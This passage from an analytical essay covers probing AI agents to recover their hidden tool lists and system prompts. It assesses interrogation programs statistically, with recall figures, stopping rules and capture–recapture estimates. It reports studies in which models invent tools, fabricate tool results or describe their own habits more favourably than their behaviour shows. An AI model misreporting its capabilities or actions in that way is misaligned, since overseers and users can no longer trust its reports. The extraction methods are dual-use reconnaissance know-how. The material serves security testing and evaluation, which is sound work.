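(Strictly, it counts tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model processes.) Unlike expected information gain, this is a count made after the reply and involves no probabilities. ExtraHerO also compares each description of what is missing with the previous one, using a similarity score that is 1 when they point in the same direction. It then decides what to do from the last few cycles:

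| Information gain in those cycles | Descriptions of what is missing | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Always below the threshold | Consistently similar | Stop work on this part |
| At or above the threshold at least once | Consistently similar | Restart in a new direction |
| Any | Dissimilar at least once | Continue |

Li and colleagues got their best results with a threshold of 0.15 for the gain and 0.90 for the similarity.

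The program restarts when the gain is high because, if replies keep adding material while the same thing stays missing, the target is probably inventing content. A restart keeps what the program has found so far and directs its questions elsewhere.

An honest agent with many tools could produce the same pattern. Suppose the draft has 100 distinct words, and three replies in a row each name two real tools and add 40 new words. The gains are 40%, 29% and 22%, all above the threshold, while the missing item is "further tools" every time. ExtraHerO would restart even though its questions were still turning up real tools.

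Later in a run, the rule can fail in the opposite direction. When the draft has 400 distinct words, a new tool that adds 20 more produces a gain of only 5%. The program would stop after several such cycles in a row, even though each had found a tool. Agent Interrogator would continue, because it counts new and updated records instead of words. A reply that describes the same tools in different words also raises the gain, even though it reveals no new tools. For tool discovery, it would be better to count new tools, and to check a few of them before deciding that a productive series of replies is invented.

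Li and colleagues tested which components of ExtraHerO mattered by measuring the share of a prompt's structural keywords it recovered. These include tool and parameter names, but also roles, subject terms and constraints. Repeatedly refining the questions alone recovered 17.08% of the keywords. Adding only the split into parts reduced this to 13.55%, and adding only the rules for stopping and restarting reduced it to 14.27%. Adding both raised it to 21.47%. According to the paper, the program got stuck in individual parts until the stopping and restarting rules moved it on.

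That explanation is plausible, but the differences are small compared with the variation between prompts. In the paper's main chatbot test, the full program averaged 30.89%, with a standard deviation of about 30 percentage points. Keyword recovery is closer to tool recall than JustAsk's similarity score, but it counts role names and tool names equally, so 21.47% is not the share of tools that ExtraHerO found.

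## How many of the tools does a run find, and when is it safe to stop?

The practice banking agent in *Interrogators* is the open-source Damn Vulnerable LLM Agent. Its basic version has two tools, and the extended version gets its Gmail tools from an MCP server run by Zapier, a company that connects online services. Samson questioned each version, including the control without tools, in 20 runs with GPT-4.1 and a cap of 5 cycles.

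| Target | Tools | Runs that found each tool | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic version | Both banking tools | 19 of 20 | 76–99% |
| Extended version | Nine tools, including the banking tools and most of the Gmail tools | 20 of 20 | 84–100% |
| Extended version | `gmail_remove_label_from_email` | 15 of 20 | 53–89% |
| Extended version | `gmail_remove_label_from_conversation` | 11 of 20 | 34–74% |
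| Extended version | `gmail_reply_to_email` | 9 of 20 | 26–66% |
| Control version | None | No invented tools in 20 runs | |

The intervals come from applying Wilson's method, a standard method for small samples, to Samson's results. Each interval is the range of true detection rates consistent with that result. The intervals are wide because there were only 20 runs, so the last two Gmail tools might be equally hard to find.

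The extended agent's hard-coded prompts did not document the Gmail tools, but the model could still describe them, presumably because the agent's software passed it the definitions from the server. Questioning can therefore find tools that someone reading only part of the code would miss.

### How much 20 runs can establish

*Interrogators* reports 100% tool detection on both the basic and the extended agent, but this describes the best runs. Only nine of the 20 runs on the extended agent found `gmail_reply_to_email`, so at most 45% found every tool. The real share may be much lower. If runs missed each of the three elusive tools independently, only about four of the 20 would have found all three (0.75 × 0.55 × 0.45 = 19%).

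Average recall was better than that. If the twelve tools in the table are the agent's full set, a run found 10.75 of them on average, or 89.6%. A tester who does a single run can expect roughly this recall, though it could be lower on an agent with more tools or vaguer descriptions.

Samson blames the cap for the missing tools. A long list takes more cycles to get through, but he used the same cap in all the tests, so the results can't rule out other causes. An agent or an analysing model could easily treat two of the three tools as one, because their names differ only in the last word. It could also mistake replying to an email for part of sending email. If that happened, raising the cap would help less than asking how similar tools differ.

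One run on the basic agent missed both of its tools, which Samson attributes to a transient error. That is plausible, because if the two misses were unrelated, the chance of both falling in the same run would be only one in 20, and every run on the extended agent found the same two tools. But a failed run like this gives the tester an empty profile, which is also the correct result for an agent without tools, so it would be sensible to repeat any run that finds nothing.

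Version 0.2.0 of the program may be more vulnerable to such errors because it can stop early. If the target's first reply is an error message and the callback passes it on as an ordinary answer, the first stage could end without finding any capabilities, leaving the second stage with nothing to ask about.

Twenty clean runs on the control version are a good result, but they don't rule out a fairly high rate of invention. If the program invented a tool in 14% of runs, it would still have about a 5% chance of 20 clean runs, so the test rules out only rates above 14% at the usual 95% confidence level.

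The control also doesn't test whether an agent that has tools invents additional ones, which is the case that matters most in practice. An agent with functions for adding and removing labels might claim another for renaming them, because such a function would fit the pattern. An agent without tools has no pattern to extend, so finding zero inventions on the control provides little evidence about the precision of a profile with twelve entries.

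No one seems to have published a repetition of the experiment with models from 2026. Newer models might describe their tools more fully, or they might be more reluctant to describe them, so the calculations below treat Samson's rates as an example of how recall can behave.

### What repeated runs add

A tool that one run misses may turn up in the next, so a tester can do several runs and combine their profiles. Suppose the agent has *T* tools and each run finds tool *i* with probability *pᵢ*, whatever happened in earlier runs. All *n* runs miss that tool with probability (1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ. Averaging over the tools gives

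expected recall = 1 − (1/*T*) Σ (1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ

For the extended agent, with its twelve tools and the observed rates, this works out as follows:

| Runs | Expected recall | Chance of finding `gmail_reply_to_email` | Chance of finding all twelve tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.6% | 45% | 19% |
| 2 | 95.3% | 70% | 52% |
| 3 | 97.7% | 83% | 75% |
| 5 | 99.4% | 95% | 93% |

The second run adds far more than the fifth. Average recall is nearly 98% after three runs, but nine easy-to-find tools account for most of that average, and one tester in four would still be missing at least one tool. The last column is probably the better guide for a security audit, since the missing tool could be the one that sends messages on a customer's behalf.

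The table treats the nine easy tools as certain to appear, but 20 successes aren't enough to prove that. If each had a 95% chance of appearing per run, expected recall after one run would be 85.8% instead of 89.6%. After three runs the difference would almost disappear, because all three would rarely miss the same easy tool.

Software testers know this pattern from fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to find faults. *Risk Estimation in Differential Fuzzing via Extreme Value Theory* (2025) mentions an earlier model of fuzzing as a weighted coupon collector's problem. In this problem, a collector draws cards at random, some rarer than others, and spends most of the time needed to complete the set waiting for the rarest. An interrogator trying to find every tool likewise spends most of the time waiting for the ones the agent seldom mentions.

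### When repeated runs are not independent

The recall formula assumes that a tool's chance of being found in one run doesn't depend on what happened in the others. Tools within a run can depend on each other, so expected recall is unaffected by the basic agent's two tools being missed together. That dependence does affect the last column of the table, which multiplies the tools' separate chances as if they were independent.

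Dependence between runs is more serious, because every run can then miss the same tool. Agent Interrogator's default temperature is low, so each run is likely to begin with much the same questions. If these questions lead the agent to describe its email tools as one broad capability, they will probably do so again in the next run. A server that keeps a history of the tester's earlier sessions may also give shorter answers in later runs because it has already given the information.

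The conditions of a test can create dependence even if the model's answers vary. Suppose a company operates two versions of its agent, and a given tool has an 80% chance of turning up in a run on one version and 10% on the other. A tester who is equally likely to reach either version has an average chance of 45%, as with `gmail_reply_to_email`. Five independent runs would miss the tool 5% of the time. If all five go to the same version, the chance of missing it is

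½ × 0.2⁵ + ½ × 0.9⁵ ≈ 30%

Five runs in one afternoon may therefore be much less informative than the table suggests. It should help to spread them over several days, start each with a new session and an empty profile, and vary the opening questions or the analysing model. The account should stay the same, though, because another account may have different tools.

Combining profiles also combines their mistakes. If each run had a 14% chance of producing an invented tool, the highest rate consistent with Samson's control, five runs would have a 53% chance of producing at least one. The tester can limit these mistakes by recording how many runs found each tool instead of just merging the lists. The tester can also use those counts to estimate how many tools are still missing.

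### Estimating the missing tools from two runs

Outside a test like Samson's, nobody knows the *pᵢ* or the number of tools. Biologists have a similar problem when they estimate the number of fish in a lake, and they use a method called capture–recapture. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back, and later make a second catch. If half of the second catch has marks, the first catch probably contained about half the fish in the lake.

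Capture-recapture came into software inspection in 1992, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*. Several inspectors check the same document, and a defect that more than one of them finds counts as recaptured. In an interrogation, each run corresponds to an inspector and each tool to a defect.

Suppose run A finds 9 tools, run B finds 10, and 8 of them are the same. Run B found 8 of run A's 9 tools, so its recall looks like 8/9, or about 89%. If its 10 tools are 89% of the total, the total is

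*N* = (9 × 10) / 8 = 11.25

The two runs together found 11 different tools, so the estimate suggests that few or none are missing. If only 5 tools had appeared in both runs, the runs would have found 14 different tools out of an estimated 18, and the tester would have had good reason to continue.

The calculation assumes that every tool is equally easy to find. When that is false, the runs overlap mainly on the easy tools, and the large overlap makes the search look more complete than it is. With large numbers, the estimate from two independent runs tends towards

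*N* ≈ (Σ *pᵢ*)² / Σ *pᵢ*²

This equals the true number of tools if all the *pᵢ* are the same and is lower otherwise. For example, an agent might have 16 tools, eight with a 90% chance of being found in each run and eight with a 10% chance. The sum of the chances is 8 and the sum of their squares is 6.56, so the estimate is 64/6.56, or 9.8 tools. Two runs would find 9.4 different tools on average. The tester would conclude that the inventory was almost complete when more than a third of the tools were missing.

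The bias is smaller with the extended agent's rates but remains. Two runs would find about 11.4 of the twelve tools on average, and the formula gives about 11.5. The formula accounts for less than a tenth of what the runs missed. A tool that has no chance of being mentioned adds nothing to either sum, so the estimate does not include it.

Research on software inspection has found the same bias in real data. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models* found that several such models tended to underestimate the number of defects, especially with fewer than four inspectors. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, attribute the underestimates to assumptions that software development doesn't fully meet, and correct the estimates with a factor based on experience. No such factor exists yet for interrogation, because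 working one out would require tests on many agents whose tools are known.

Some capture–recapture models allow for unequal chances of discovery. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018), which uses capture–recapture to predict the total number of bugs in software tested by a crowd, sorts the models by whether all bugs are equally likely to be found and whether all testers are equally good. Repeated runs of one interrogator call for a model in which some tools are easier to find than others but all runs are equally good at finding them. A tester who combines Agent Interrogator with another program should let the runs differ too. These models need more than two runs, and *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) puts the minimum for suitable results at four inspectors.

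Estimates can also be too high. If run B lists one of the eight shared tools under a garbled name, the scorer counts only seven matches, and the estimate rises from 11.25 to 12.9 even though the agent's tools haven't changed. Giving run B the profile from run A, with instructions to look for something else, also raises the estimate because it deliberately reduces the overlap. That may be a good way to find tools, but it invalidates the calculation.

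### Using the tools that appeared once or twice

After several runs, the most useful evidence about missing tools comes from the tools found least often. If several tools appeared only once, there are probably more like them that haven't appeared at all, but there is little sign of others that are slightly harder to find if every tool appeared in at least four of five runs.

The statistician Anne Chao turned this idea into a formula. Let *S* be the number of different tools found in *t* runs, *f₁* the number found in exactly one run, and *f₂* the number found in exactly two. The estimated total is

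*S* + ((*t* − 1) / *t*) × *f₁*² / (2*f₂*)

Suppose five runs find twelve tools, three of them in only one run and two in exactly two runs. The estimate is 12 + 0.8 × 9/4 = 13.8, so about two tools are missing. If no tool appears in exactly two runs, the formula divides by zero, so a corrected version replaces the last fraction with *f₁*(*f₁* − 1) / (2(*f₂* + 1)).

Chao's formula handles unequal chances better than the two-run calculation does, but it estimates a minimum, because it derives from an inequality that sets a lower bound on the size of a population (Chao and Colwell, 2017, *Thirty years of progeny from Chao's inequality*). An agent could have five more tools that each turn up once in a hundred runs, and they would hardly affect the counts. An estimate of "about 14" therefore means "probably at least 14", provided the entries that appeared once are real.

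Good–Turing, a related method, estimates how many new tools the next run would find. A tool that appeared in only one run would have been a new discovery if that run had come last. In the example, three tools each appeared in only one of the five runs, so the last run would have added 3/5 = 0.6 new tools on average, across all possible orderings of the runs. A sixth run should add about as many, or slightly fewer. A tester can compare that number with the price of the run.

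*Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) applies the same family of methods to estimate how many theorems a language model knows but hasn't yet stated. It uses a smoothed version of the Good–Turing estimate because the original, though correct on average, varies extremely widely. This variation matters even more for tools because the counts are so small. If one of the three tools that appeared once was made up, the expected number of new tools in the next run falls from 0.6 to 0.4.

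In Samson's 20 runs on the extended agent, the least frequently found of the reported tools appeared nine times. Because no tool appeared only once or twice, both methods give an estimate of zero missing tools. This supports treating the twelve tools as all that his procedure could find on that agent, but it isn't evidence about tools that his questions would never have brought up.

### A test of these estimates on software

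The best-documented use of these formulas is in fuzzing. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treats each path through a program's code as a species and each test input as a caught animal. Böhme ran AFL, a widely used fuzzer, for a week on libjpeg-turbo, a library that reads images. The table shows the results after 12 and 24 hours, with totals estimated using Chao's formula.

| | 12 hours | 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
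| Paths found | 4,944 | about 5,090 |
| Paths that only one input had followed | 447 | 95 |
| Paths that exactly two inputs had followed | 70 | 42 |
| Estimated total number of paths | about 6,370 | about 5,200 |
| Estimated share found | 78% | 98% |
| Chance that the next input finds a new path | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |

The estimates supported continuing after 12 hours, but Böhme suggests that a tester should probably stop after 24. At 24 hours, the formula put the number of undiscovered paths at roughly 110, but about 300 remained. By the end of the week the fuzzer had found 5,392 paths, more than the total estimated at 24 hours. The 12-hour estimate had been too high by nearly a thousand.

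Across six programs and a combined 8.2 months of fuzzing, Böhme reports reasonably low bias and high precision, both of which improved as the tests went on. The errors for the image library don't refute this, since it is only one of his cases, but they show that a single estimate can be far off even with more than 60 million inputs. An interrogator has far less data to work with, perhaps five runs and a dozen tools.

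One likely reason for the errors is that AFL builds new inputs from earlier ones that proved useful, while the formulas assume inputs are drawn at random. An interrogator that bases each question on the last reply breaks the same assumption within a run. Separate runs that each start with an empty profile are closer to random draws, so it is better to count the runs in which a tool appears than the replies that mention it.

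Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing*, consider the reliability of these estimates an open question. They propose testing twelve such formulas on artificial programs whose reachable code is known in advance. For programs where it isn't known, they propose dividing the same data into larger or smaller units and comparing the estimated totals. The choice of unit shouldn't change the total much, so a large change suggests the formula is unreliable.

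A tester with twelve runs, for example, can apply the same check by calculating Chao's estimate from the single runs and again after combining them into six pairs. Estimates of 14 and 15 tools would be reassuring, but 14 and 22 would be a reason not to put much trust in either.

### How much an empty cycle proves

Agent Interrogator uses a much simpler rule, ending a loop after one cycle that finds nothing new. Suppose the loop has found every tool but one, and each further cycle has a 30% chance of revealing it. The loop would then miss that tool 70% of the time. A rule that waits for three empty cycles in a row would miss it 0.7³ ≈ 34% of the time.

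| Chance that a cycle reveals the remaining tool | Missed after 1 empty cycle | Missed after 3 | Missed after 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 13% | 3% |
| 30% | 70% | 34% | 17% |
| 10% | 90% | 73% | 59% |

The rule works better when many tools are left. If three remain, each with an independent 30% chance of being found in a given cycle, one cycle misses all of them only 34% of the time. One empty cycle is therefore decent evidence that the loop isn't missing many easily found tools, but weak evidence that it has found them all.

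Böhme's fuzzing test shows that the time since the last discovery can be a misleading guide to when to stop. At 12 hours, AFL had gone 18 minutes without finding a new path, although the Good–Turing estimate of the average wait was about a minute and a half. At 24 hours, it had found a new path just 31 seconds earlier, but the estimated wait had grown to 15 minutes. A tester who went by the time since the last discovery would have been tempted to stop at 12 hours and continue at 24, the opposite of what the estimates supported.

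Waiting for three empty cycles adds two questions to each loop, or eight in total for an agent with three capabilities, which has four loops. The cap on cycles also has to rise, because with a cap of 5, a loop that makes discoveries in each of its first three cycles has only two left, too few to reach three empty ones.

If the tester can't apply the stricter rule everywhere, it is best used in the first stage. A capability missed there never gets its own loop, so all the tools behind it may be lost, whereas a miss in the second stage loses only one tool. For the bank's agent, failing to record disputed payments as a capability could leave `open_dispute`, `get_dispute` and `add_evidence` out of the profile.

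The tester also has to choose between longer runs and more runs. *Interrogators* recommends adjusting the cap and doing several runs on agents with many tools. With three capabilities, one run with a cap of 10 and two runs with a cap of 5 have the same limit of 40 questions. With two shorter runs, the tester can use the overlap between their results in calculations, and a transient error that would ruin a single run is less likely to ruin both. The longer run is better if the agent lists its tools in a fixed order, because two short runs could both stop at the same point in the list.

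The runs on Samson seem to have missed tools more by chance than because of a fixed stopping point, since even the tool found least often appeared in nearly half of them. Several short runs are a reasonable choice for an agent like that. If every run finds the same tools and the loops keep reaching the cap, the tester should raise the cap before doing more runs.

How many runs are enough depends on how elusive a tool the tester is willing to miss. To have a 95% chance of finding a tool that turns up in a share *p* of runs, the number of independent runs must be at least

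*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

To have a 95% chance of finding a tool that appears in half of all runs, five runs are enough. A tool that appears in 30% of runs takes nine, and one that appears in 10% takes 29. Five runs would miss the 10% tool 59% of the time, and even Samson's 20 runs would miss it 12% of the time. At 20 questions a run, 29 runs could mean sending the target 580 messages. A company testing its own agent may accept that, but it is likely to exceed the limits of a public website.

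## How accurate is what the agent says about its tools?

Repeating the interrogation finds more tools but doesn't correct wrong entries. Entries can be wrong in six main ways, and each error can come from either the target's reply or the interrogator's analysis of it.

| Error | How the target's reply can cause it | How the interrogator's analysis can cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented tool | The agent claims a tool it lacks | The analysing model mistakes a product feature, such as the low-balance alert, for a tool |
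| One tool split in two | The agent uses two names for the same tool | Two descriptions of the tool get different identifiers |
| Two tools merged | The agent covers both with one phrase, such as "managing labels" | The analysing model treats two similar names as one |
| Altered name | The agent says "transaction lookup" instead of `search_transactions` | The analysing model garbles a name that the agent gave correctly |
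| Wrong or missing parameter | The agent leaves out the limit or adds a category | The analysing model turns "the account" into `account_number` |
| Guessed return type | The agent infers it from the tool's purpose | The analysing model fills the field although the agent said nothing about it |

A tester with a log of the replies can usually find the cause of an error. If the reply contains `search_transactions` and the profile has a different name, the analysis went wrong. If the profile matches the reply and is still wrong, the target made the mistake. The tester can try to correct an analysis error by having a better model reread the saved replies, without sending the target another message. A mistake in the reply calls for a new question or other evidence.

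Analysis can also miss a false claim. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) looks for fabricated tool use, in which an agent claims a result came from a tool when it got no output from one. A rule-based detector caught only 66–73% of the cases that language-model judges caught. The judges also make mistakes, but an interrogator that relies on simple rules will probably miss many false claims.

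### Claims to tools that the agent lacks

Invented tools are the best-documented of these errors. *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tested for them using 296 tools. For each tool, a language model wrote a request that only that tool could fulfil. The tool was then withheld, so the model being tested had either no tools or a single irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The correct response was a statement that the right tool was missing. A model that failed might instead make up a `get_current_time` function, along with its output, when asked for the time in a particular town.

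| Model | Failures with no tools | Failures with one irrelevant tool |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.8% | 54.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on a reasoning model's output | 74.3% | 78.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.5% | 99.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on a reasoning model's output | 96.3% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 4.1% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 5.4% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 5.1% | 46.6% |
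| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 8.8% | 50.7% |

Samson's control, which gave the agent no tools, did not test an agent that has some tools and claims to have others. The last column comes closest to that case, but it overstates the problem because it also counts attempts to use the irrelevant tool. For Qwen3-8B, the rise from 4.1% to 36.2% could be mostly misuse of that tool rather than invention of others.

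Reasoning made the failures more common in every pair. To find out why, Yin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to call tools with and without a written reasoning step, using the same data and rewards. When the model had no tools available, its failure rate rose from 34.8% to 41.4% after training without the reasoning step, and to 90.2% after training with it. The version trained with reasoning also became better at calling tools that did exist. Instructions in the prompt reduced the failures only slightly, so a tester shouldn't expect much from a reminder to list only real tools.

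These are small models, but larger ones have had the same problem. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test with 500 prompts that need tools the model doesn't have, such as a database query or a way to run code. Claude Opus 4.6 avoided pretending to have them in only 26.0% of cases and Opus 4.5 in 35.1%. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 61.8%, so size is a poor guide to performance on this test. Mythos Preview scored 84.8%, while earlier models often wrote out fake tool calls and results. Anthropic also claims gains on similar measures for Opus 4.7, according to the news article *Anthropic Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, fewer hallucinations* (2026).

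Both tests probably exaggerate the risk for an interrogator. They give the model a job it can't do without a tool, which makes it more likely to pretend, whereas an interrogator only asks which tools exist. Samson's control agent invented nothing in 20 runs. Nobody seems to have directly measured how accurately a 2026 model lists its own tools.

Follow-up questions can bring back some of the agent's temptation to make things up. "What parameters does your refund tool take?" assumes that there is a refund tool. In a separate test of false assumptions, *Honesty & Hallucinations* reports that Mythos Preview rejected them 80.0% of the time and Haiku 4.5 only 56.7%. If an agent has already invented a refund tool, asking about the tool's parameters may produce two or three plausible ones. The profile then describes a nonexistent tool in detail, which makes it more convincing. It is safer to ask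 first whether the agent has such a tool, in a way that makes "no" an easy answer.

An agent's account of how it uses its tools deserves less trust than its list of them. *AgentHabit* (2026) asked 14 models multiple-choice questions about their own habits, ten times each, and compared the answers with their behaviour on tasks. The models chose "explicit admission" as their usual way of handling their own mistakes in 96.4% of answers, but it was the observed behaviour only 22.9% of the time on the tasks. The instructions asked for typical rather than ideal behaviour, but the models seem to have described what a good assistant would do.

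The bank's agent can copy `transaction_id` from the definition of `open_dispute`. If it adds that it always asks the customer to confirm before opening a dispute, it may have no text to copy that from. The claim could come from the agent's instructions, or it could be what customers would like to hear. A tester should keep such claims out of the tool's entry or mark them as unverified.

### Scoring the tools and then the parameters

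Suppose an agent has 12 tools and its profile has 11 entries. Nine entries match different real tools, one is a duplicate, and one describes a tool that doesn't exist. Recall is 9/12, or 75%. Removing the duplicate leaves ten entries, so precision is 9/10, or 90%.

Without that step, precision would be 9/11 (82%) if the scorer counted the duplicate as wrong, or 10/11 (91%) if the scorer counted it as right. Counting duplicates as right can hide errors. If the profile listed all nine real tools twice, precision would rise to 18/19 (95%), even though the profile would contain the same single invented tool and no more information.

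A misnamed tool can lower both scores. Suppose one of the nine matches lists `search_transactions` as "account history", and a strict scorer rejects it. The real tool now counts as missing and its entry counts as invented, so recall falls to 8/12, or 67%, and precision to 8/10, or 80%. Merging two real tools into one entry lowers only recall, because the entry still matches a real tool but the other tool has no entry of its own.

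Parameters need separate scores. The simplest approach is to score only the parameters of the nine tools that the profile got right. Suppose those tools have 30 real parameters and the profile lists 32, of which 24 have the right name. Of those 24, 18 also have the right type and are correctly marked as required or optional.

| What counts as correct | Parameter recall | Parameter precision |
|---|---|---|
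| Name alone | 24/30 = 80% | 24/32 = 75% |
| Name, type and whether it is required | 18/30 = 60% | 18/32 = 56% |

This profile's tool precision is 90%, but little more than half of the parameters it lists are fully correct. The tool scores alone would therefore make the profile look much better than it is.

The scorer also has to decide whether to count the parameters of the three missing tools. If those tools have another ten parameters in total, recall by name over the whole agent is 24/40, or 60%. This lower figure measures how much of the agent's interface the interrogation recovered. The figure for matched tools is better for judging the quality of the descriptions, because it doesn't count a missing tool twice.

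Return types are harder to score because many tool definitions don't include one. If only two of the nine matched tools declare a return format, a scorer can check the profile against those two and count its return types for the other seven as unsupported, even where they match the code. Including all nine in one accuracy figure would credit the program for lucky guesses about tools with obvious outputs.

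### Agreement as a substitute for the ground truth

A tester who doesn't have the real tool list can still check whether the agent gives the same answer more than once. JustAsk, the program for recovering system prompts, does this with a consistency score. It uses an OpenAI model to convert each recovered text into a list of 3,072 numbers that represents the text's meaning, then compares two lists to calculate a similarity score of up to 1.

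The score combines two comparisons. Self-consistency is the similarity between texts recovered by repeating one type of question, and cross-type consistency is the similarity between texts recovered by different types:

consistency = (self-consistency + cross-type consistency) / 2

Zheng and colleagues count an extraction as successful if this average is at least 0.7. They reason that when the question changes, a model reading from real instructions should keep giving the same content, while one making up its answer should give something different.

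There is some evidence that this works. In tests with known prompts, the consistency score had a correlation of 0.94 with the recovered text's similarity to the real prompt. The text that JustAsk recovered from Grok 4.1 Fast had a similarity of 0.89 to the Grok system prompt published by xAI. Zheng and colleagues also compared what they recovered from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, with prompts that somebody else had extracted from its software package. The two versions agreed on which tools certain sub-agents were not allowed to use, which is the evidence here closest to tool discovery.

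The correlation doesn't show that the score can distinguish accurate extractions from inaccurate ones when they come from different models. Zheng and colleagues measured the correlation as conversations with the models progressed, and a longer conversation may raise both numbers just by producing more text. Grok was also an unusually easy case, since it was the only one of the 41 models tested that gave its actual prompt text rather than a paraphrase.

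Three models appear both in the test of 41 models, where the prompts were mostly unknown, and in a controlled test with known prompts and no instruction to keep them secret:

| Model | Consistency in the first test | Similarity to the real prompt in the second |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.909 | 0.790 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.874 | 0.600 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.850 | 0.702 |

A consistency score of 0.87 does not mean 87% accuracy. Claude Opus 4.5 was more consistent than Gemini 3 Pro in the first test but less accurate in the second. The two tests used different prompts, so comparing them isn't a direct check of the score.

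All 41 models passed the threshold of 0.7, so it is also too low to separate good extractions from bad ones, at least on these models. Only 30 would have passed at 0.80, and 19 at 0.85.

### How a wrong answer can be stable

Many of the texts that passed contained little specific information. Zheng and colleagues classify 68% of the extractions as weak, meaning they gave the model's basic identity and generic guidelines about being helpful and avoiding harm. Another 29% had detailed structure and specific rules. In a worked example from the paper, two replies name the same developer, claim to value helpfulness, safety and honesty, and decline harmful requests in slightly different words. Zheng and colleagues treat the replies' similarity score of 0.891 as a high-confidence success, though almost any commercial assistant could have written either reply without reading a system prompt.

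The same could happen with tools. If an agent answers five different questions by saying that it can search for information, analyse data and help with writing, its replies agree almost perfectly but may not include a single tool name.

Eleven of the 41 models named the wrong developer. Zheng and colleagues questioned those models again in several ways, and six never named the right one. Three gave the right answer when shown which service they were running on, and the other two were right only some of the time. Zheng and colleagues attribute the errors to training on text that other companies' models had written.

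Step3, a model from the Chinese company StepFun, gave three different answers about its origin. It correctly named StepFun under one type of question, but named DeepSeek under three others and OpenAI under a fifth. It still passed, with an average consistency of 0.770 (0.851 for self-consistency and 0.689 for cross-type consistency), because the similarity score covers the whole text and a contradiction about one important fact barely lowers it. A profile in which two runs disagree about a single tool could pass for the same reason.

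An agent is probably less likely to misreport its tools than to misreport who developed it. Tool definitions are normally in the text the model is reading, whereas it may have to rely on its training alone to identify its developer. The error rate of 11 in 41 therefore shouldn't carry over to tools. But if an agent uses its training to fill a gap in what it knows about its tools, the answer may be equally stable.

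How strongly repeated mentions suggest that a tool is real depends on why the agent invents tools, as a calculation with made-up rates shows. Suppose an agent mentions a real tool in 90% of relevant replies, and a certain tool appears in three replies out of three. If inventions are random slips, each with a 5% chance of appearing in a reply, the three mentions are (0.9/0.05)³, or about 5,800, times as likely for a real tool as for an invented one. But if the agent has a fixed false belief and mentions the nonexistent tool in 80% of replies, the ratio is only (0.9/0.8)³, or about 1.4, so the three mentions are almost no evidence that the tool exists. The tester can't tell from the replies which case applies.

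Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that, without a known prompt, their score measures agreement rather than accuracy. Their records also leave some doubt about how often they calculated it. According to the caption of their full results table, they recorded self-consistency for two models and cross-type consistency for 32, but the table has both numbers for all 41. For one of those models, MiniMax M2.1, their log shows a single attempt and a note that no further validation was necessary.

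Agreement is still useful for deciding which entries to check first. In *Consistency Is Not Correction*, Sethi (2026) found that for a small model, agreement between answers to reworded versions of a question ranked correct answers above wrong ones almost perfectly, with a score of 0.990 out of 1. But replacing the answers with low agreement changed no outcomes and took 4.32 times as many calls to the model. For a tool profile, this suggests that an entry with conflicting replies deserves a closer look, but asking again may not correct it. Sethi also cites work from 2026 that found agreement was a weaker guide for over-confident frontier models, which may be the ones testers most want to examine.

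A study of tool use gives more favourable evidence for treating agreement as a sign of accuracy. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models on 19 tasks, ten times each, and compared their tool calls between runs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity was 0.87 for the sequence of tools and 0.69 for the arguments. The models completed 90.2% of runs correctly where their choice of tools was stable, and 61.2% where it was less stable. This evidence is indirect, because the experiment measured what agents did with their tools, not how they described them. Most of the models were also from 2025 or earlier.

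Yagubyan also found that fewer than 5% of final replies matched word for word, even when the tool calls behind them were identical. It therefore makes more sense to compare the tools that two runs found than the text of their replies. If one run finds nine tools, another finds ten, and they share eight, the overlap is 8 of 11 distinct tools, or 73%. Unlike a similarity score for the whole text, this comparison also identifies the three tools that only one run found.

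### Why similar text can mean the opposite

Text similarity can mislead even when the tester has the real definitions. Li and colleagues, who built ExtraHerO, give the example of an instruction that an agent should access the user's calendar, identify upcoming meetings and summarise the scheduled events. They compare it with two possible extractions. The first repeats the instruction almost word for word but says that the agent must refuse to do each of these things. The second uses different words and a structured format, but correctly describes an operation that retrieves future appointments from the calendar and produces a short overview.

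| Measure, out of 100 | Reversed meaning | Correct paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 59.11 | 2.54 |
| ROUGE-L | 84.00 | 27.27 |
| METEOR | 93.79 | 25.30 |
| BERTScore | 96.72 | 86.53 |

All four measures score the wrong extraction higher. The first three depend mainly on shared words and their order, and the reversed sentence keeps nearly all the words of the original. BERTScore uses a language model to compare words by meaning, so it scores the paraphrase much higher than the other three do, but still below the reversed sentence.

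*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* reports a similar problem. It tested how a wrong argument in one tool call affects an agent's final answer. A check for words from the correct answer got the direction of the effect wrong, because an answer about the wrong city still contained many of those words.

Li and colleagues recommend giving more weight to measures that compare whole sentences, and adding their count of structural keywords. That count also has a weakness, because a search for "calendar", "meetings" and "summary" would still find all three words in the reversed sentence.

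A tool definition has separate fields, so a scorer can avoid most of this problem by comparing them one at a time. Suppose the bank's `open_dispute` tool only prepares a draft for a member of staff to approve, but the profile describes it as submitting the dispute immediately. The two descriptions may share nine words out of ten. A scorer with a separate field for what the tool changes would mark that field wrong, however similar the rest of the text is.

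## Can an agent's behaviour confirm or reveal tools?

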